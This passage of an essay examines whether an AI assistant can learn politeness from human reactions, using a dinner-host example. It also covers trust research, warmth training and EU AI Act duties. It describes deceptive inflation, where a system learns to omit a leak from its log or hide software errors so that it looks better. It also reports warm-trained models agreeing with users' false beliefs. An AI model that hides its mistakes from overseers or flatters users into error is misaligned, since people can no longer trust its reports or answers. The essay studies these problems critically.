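| Situation | Reward for revealing under rule A | Reward for revealing under rule B |
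|---|---|---|
| Any earlier dinner, with the host at the table | −1 | −1 |
| Tom asks while the host is upstairs | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 | 0.3 |

Saying nothing earns 0, so an assistant that follows rule A keeps quiet and one that follows rule B tells Tom. The assistant can't learn from the earlier dinners which rule is right, because both predict every wince equally well. If it gave each rule a probability of 50 per cent before the first dinner, it should still do so after the thousandth. The expected reward for telling Tom is then 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so it should keep quiet. But if it had initially given rule A a probability below 30 per cent, it would tell him.

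The host's anger would be evidence for rule A, but it would come only after the leak, and only if she found out. She could prevent the leak by stating the rule in advance. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces ambiguity if each can rule out something the other can't. They also find that most types of feedback have similar ambiguities within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. An assistant might therefore learn more from observing the host for an evening elsewhere than from a second camera at her usual dinners.

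Moving to a new environment can be risky even if the system knows every situation in it. Skalse and colleagues show that if actions have different effects there, many types of feedback place almost no constraint on the reward for those actions. Their result allows the reward to depend on what happens after an action and doesn't assume that some rewards are more plausible than others. A language model does start with such assumptions, which may well lead it to rule A, but the guarantee then rests on what it learned from text rather than on the host's winces.

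### What nobody notices

People can react only to what they notice. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a person sees only part of what a system does and forms beliefs about the rest. A system that learns from her judgements then maximizes how good events look to her:

apparent value = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

Here s is a possible course of events, G(s) is its real value to her, o is what she observes, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after observing o. The sum is over all possible courses of events.

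Suppose the assistant told Tom about the job while the host was upstairs, a leak she values at −2. If the log records the leak, she rates the evening −2. If the log omits it, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing happened (worth 0) and a 10 per cent chance of a leak, so she rates the evening 0.9·0 + 0.1·(−2) = −0.2. Omitting the entry raises her rating by 1.8, although the leak is just as bad.

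Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better because the person overestimates it more. In their example, an assistant installing software learns to hide error messages from a user who takes their absence as a good sign. The system need not intend to deceive, because the feedback favours hiding the errors.

The system may also do something worse to look better, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. An assistant that announced at dinner, "I have just kept a private message to myself," would get credit for its discretion but make everyone wonder about the message. Lang and colleagues prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happens, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

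They also tested whether accounting for what the person can see helps. In four simulated software installations, standard learning always chose the wrong action. A version that knew the simulated person's beliefs chose correctly in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, the feedback was still consistent with more than one reward.

A partial remedy they mention is to combine quick judgements based on limited information with a few more laborious ones based on everything that happened. The host could check a full recording of one evening in every fifty. This might expose a misleading log, but she would have to record her guests.

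### Learning at other people's expense

A system that learns by trial has to offend people before it can learn from their reactions. That may be tolerable when it stands too close to someone, but once Tom has learned about the job, nobody can make him forget it. Early mistakes may also have a lasting effect on trust. In one experiment, people's trust in an automated system fell even though its accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent. When the system started at 70 per cent instead, their trust rose as it improved. If an assistant behaves badly in its first month, the family may therefore stop using it before its manners improve.

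People also disagree, and those who react most have the most influence. Suppose a family's teenager supplies 60 of every 100 reactions, the two parents together supply 38, and the grandmother supplies 2. The teenager likes loud announcements (+1), the parents don't care (0), and the grandmother hates them (−1). The average over all reactions is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, so the assistant keeps making them. If each of the four people counts equally, the average is 0. Counting people equally corrects for how often the teenager reacts, but not for how much each person has at stake. Cobot's designers similarly limited the influence of a few active users.

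A company that pools reactions from many households has the same problem on a larger scale, because most of its feedback comes from the groups with the most users. Norms vary between societies, so an assistant that pleases the majority may regularly offend everyone else. Learning separately for each household helps, but it gives the assistant far fewer reactions to learn from and doesn't settle disagreements within a household.

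### Safeguards and their costs

A fixed prohibition can stop some offences before they happen, but only those the designer has thought of. If the designer forbids the assistant to reveal private messages to anyone but their owner, the rule applies even when Tom asks while the host is upstairs. But the assistant still has to recognize which messages are private and who is asking. The rule may also do harm in an emergency, for example if the host is out and a message says that Tom's son is in hospital.

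The assistant can also ask the host when it is unsure. Suppose interrupting her does 1 unit of harm and revealing something she wanted kept private does 10. If asking always prevents the mistake, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistake is above 10 per cent. An assistant that gave rules A and B equal probability would therefore ask before answering Tom, but one that had settled on rule B would not, because it would see no risk. Asking works only if the system keeps track of the different rules that fit its experience. The question itself can also reveal too much, for example if Tom hears the assistant ask, "May I tell Tom about your new job?"

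Panels of outside judges could speak for people who never get to react, such as the groom in the wedding speech. But panels cost money, and users lose privacy when outsiders review their conversations. The judges also bring their own manners and don't know the household, so they might find a family joke insulting or miss an insult that only the brother would understand. They are better at identifying gross offences than at deciding what one family would prefer.

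*Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) also proposes that people who work in teams with machines give separate feedback on whether an action is effective and whether it is acceptable. For example, a robot may get served fastest by pushing to the front of a queue, but this is unacceptable. In the paper's framework, called STAR, the system learns to predict both kinds of feedback. It then checks possible actions against a "social filter", starting with the one it expects to be most effective, and takes the first one that passes.

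The separation matters because a single reward lets a large benefit outweigh an offence. If the guests' laughter adds 5 to the reward and revealing a secret subtracts 3, the total is 2 and the assistant reveals the secret. A filter that recognized the offence would block the disclosure no matter how much the guests laughed.

Alkoby and colleagues described the framework without reporting an experiment. STAR requires people to give explicit feedback, and it treats each act as either acceptable or unacceptable. Because the filter learns from offences that people have marked, somebody has to suffer the first one unless the filter starts with some prohibitions. It can also make mistakes. If the assistant would otherwise commit a gross offence once in 1,000 interactions and the filter catches 95 per cent of such offences, one gets through in every 20,000 interactions. The filter will catch far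 fewer if it and the assistant both rely on a camera that has missed a guest.

With these safeguards, a designer can reasonably claim that an assistant is polite on average in familiar situations and that certain gross offences are very unlikely. But the assistant may not be polite for the right reasons, because a filter blocks an act without making the underlying system care about the people the filter protects.

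### Trusting a courteous machine

Premise 5 is that politeness learned from reactions gives good reason for trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Such trust can be foolish. It is warranted when someone relies on a system as much as its dependability justifies. A person relies on an assistant too much if she lets it handle her messages after it has leaked several of them, and too little if she still checks every calendar entry after years without an error.

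Politeness is a reason to trust a system only if polite systems tend to be more dependable than rude ones. In people, politeness and dependability are somewhat connected, since a guest who is careful not to embarrass his host may also keep her secrets. But a company can train an assistant to be polite without making it more careful with messages.

In 2004, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller reported an experiment suggesting that people respond to manners even in a machine with no face or voice. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, steered and managed the fuel in a flight simulator while an automated adviser sent text messages to help them diagnose engine faults. The adviser was right about either 6 or 8 out of 10 faults.

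The polite version gave five seconds' warning before offering advice. It didn't suggest a check the person was already making, and it waited for them to finish one check before suggesting the next. The rude version interrupted without warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and urged them on to the next check too soon.

People diagnosed more faults correctly when the adviser was more reliable, and also when it was polite. They did almost as well with the polite but less reliable adviser as with the rude but more reliable one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern, so politeness raised trust even though it did not make the advice more accurate.

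Some of this seemingly unwarranted trust may have been deserved, because people did better with the polite adviser even though its advice was no more accurate. To check whether interruptions alone explained the result, Parasuraman and Miller gave four other people general reminders that did not tell them what to check. Performance and trust did not differ significantly between reminders that interrupted and those that did not. Four people are too few to settle the question, and sixteen is also a small sample.

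*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) also compared good and bad etiquette in a machine without human features, at 60 and 80 per cent reliability. In a thesis with a very similar design, people again trusted the polite automation but performed better with the rude version in some conditions. Politeness may therefore affect trust more consistently than it affects performance.

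Too much restraint can be dangerous. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its satellite positioning signal when an antenna cable frayed. The autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position and no longer corrected for wind and tide, but nothing drew the crew's attention to the change. The ship ran aground off Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue cost about seven million dollars. Parasuraman and Miller suggest that the crew took the lack of a warning to mean that all was well, as they would have with a human colleague. An assistant that had learned from people's winces never to interrupt might stay silent when the host needed to know something at once.

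### Warmer and less accurate

Training a language model to be warm can also make it less dependable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style without changing the facts, then trained GPT-4o itself and four smaller models on the result.

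The four tests covered medical questions, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Before warmth training, the models were wrong on 4 to 35 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and the test. The training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase (8.6 points) on medical questions. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average increase on any of the four tests.

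The gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals' widened to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the earth was flat, and a warm model sympathized and agreed.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The shorter length of the warm replies doesn't explain it either, since error rates were still 7 points higher after adjusting for length. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it,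 had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The experiment does not show that warmth has to reduce accuracy. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, and companies may use training methods that protect accuracy better. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied a similar idea to safety. They found that warmth training made models easier to talk into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found similar refusal rates before and after warmth training. Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant's replies were warm but calming. They report that this reduced the problem, which suggests that part of the damage comes from training data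 in which warmth always accompanies agreement.

Warmth also differs from politeness. It mainly serves positive face, and a warm system that tells a sad person the earth is flat shows little regard for them. But people tend to react well to warmth, so a system that learns from their reactions will probably become warmer. If it also becomes less accurate, users will trust it more even though it deserves less trust.

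Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim, but a narrower version is reasonable. If an assistant has been polite to a family for a year, the family has good reason to rely on its manners at similar gatherings, where the people affected are present and can see what it does. They need separate evidence to rely on it for facts or secrets. A tester could send the host a harmless but private message and have a friend ask the assistant about it while the host is out. Passing many such tests would be much better evidence of discretion than good manners at a hundred dinners.

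### A camera at the table

An assistant that learns from faces has to watch them, which gives people a new reason to distrust it. To interpret a wince, it needs a record of how often the host winces anyway, so it has to observe ordinary conversation as well as reactions to what it says. Over time it might learn that the host tenses whenever her brother mentions money, or that one guest never laughs at her husband's jokes. It would then hold information that people have never told anyone, even though it is meant to protect their privacy.

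The host can consent to this when she installs the assistant, but she can't consent for her guests. They may find out only after they arrive, when refusing is awkward because the alternative is to leave. Telling them is clearly right, but it makes their reactions less spontaneous and so less informative.

Designers can reduce the intrusion by processing the images inside the device and deleting them at once. But without the recordings, nobody can check later whether the assistant interpreted a reaction correctly or whether its log is misleading. The host could also switch the camera off when she has company, but then the assistant would learn nothing on the evenings when manners matter most.

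The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Since February 2025 it has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover a private dinner as such, but a home can be a workplace for a nanny or a carer. Typed messages are not biometric data, so a chatbot that learns from written complaints falls outside these rules.

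Since 2 August 2026, organizations that use emotion recognition have also had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that these organizations must handle any personal data in line with EU data protection law. Emotion recognition also counts as a high-risk use where the Act permits it. The stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026 too, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

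The Act requires whoever uses the system under their own authority to inform people, but it exempts personal, non-professional use. A company that runs the assistant as a service may have its own duties, depending on how much control it has. The host probably has no duty under the Act to tell her guests that the assistant is reading their faces, so they may have to rely on her being polite enough to do so.
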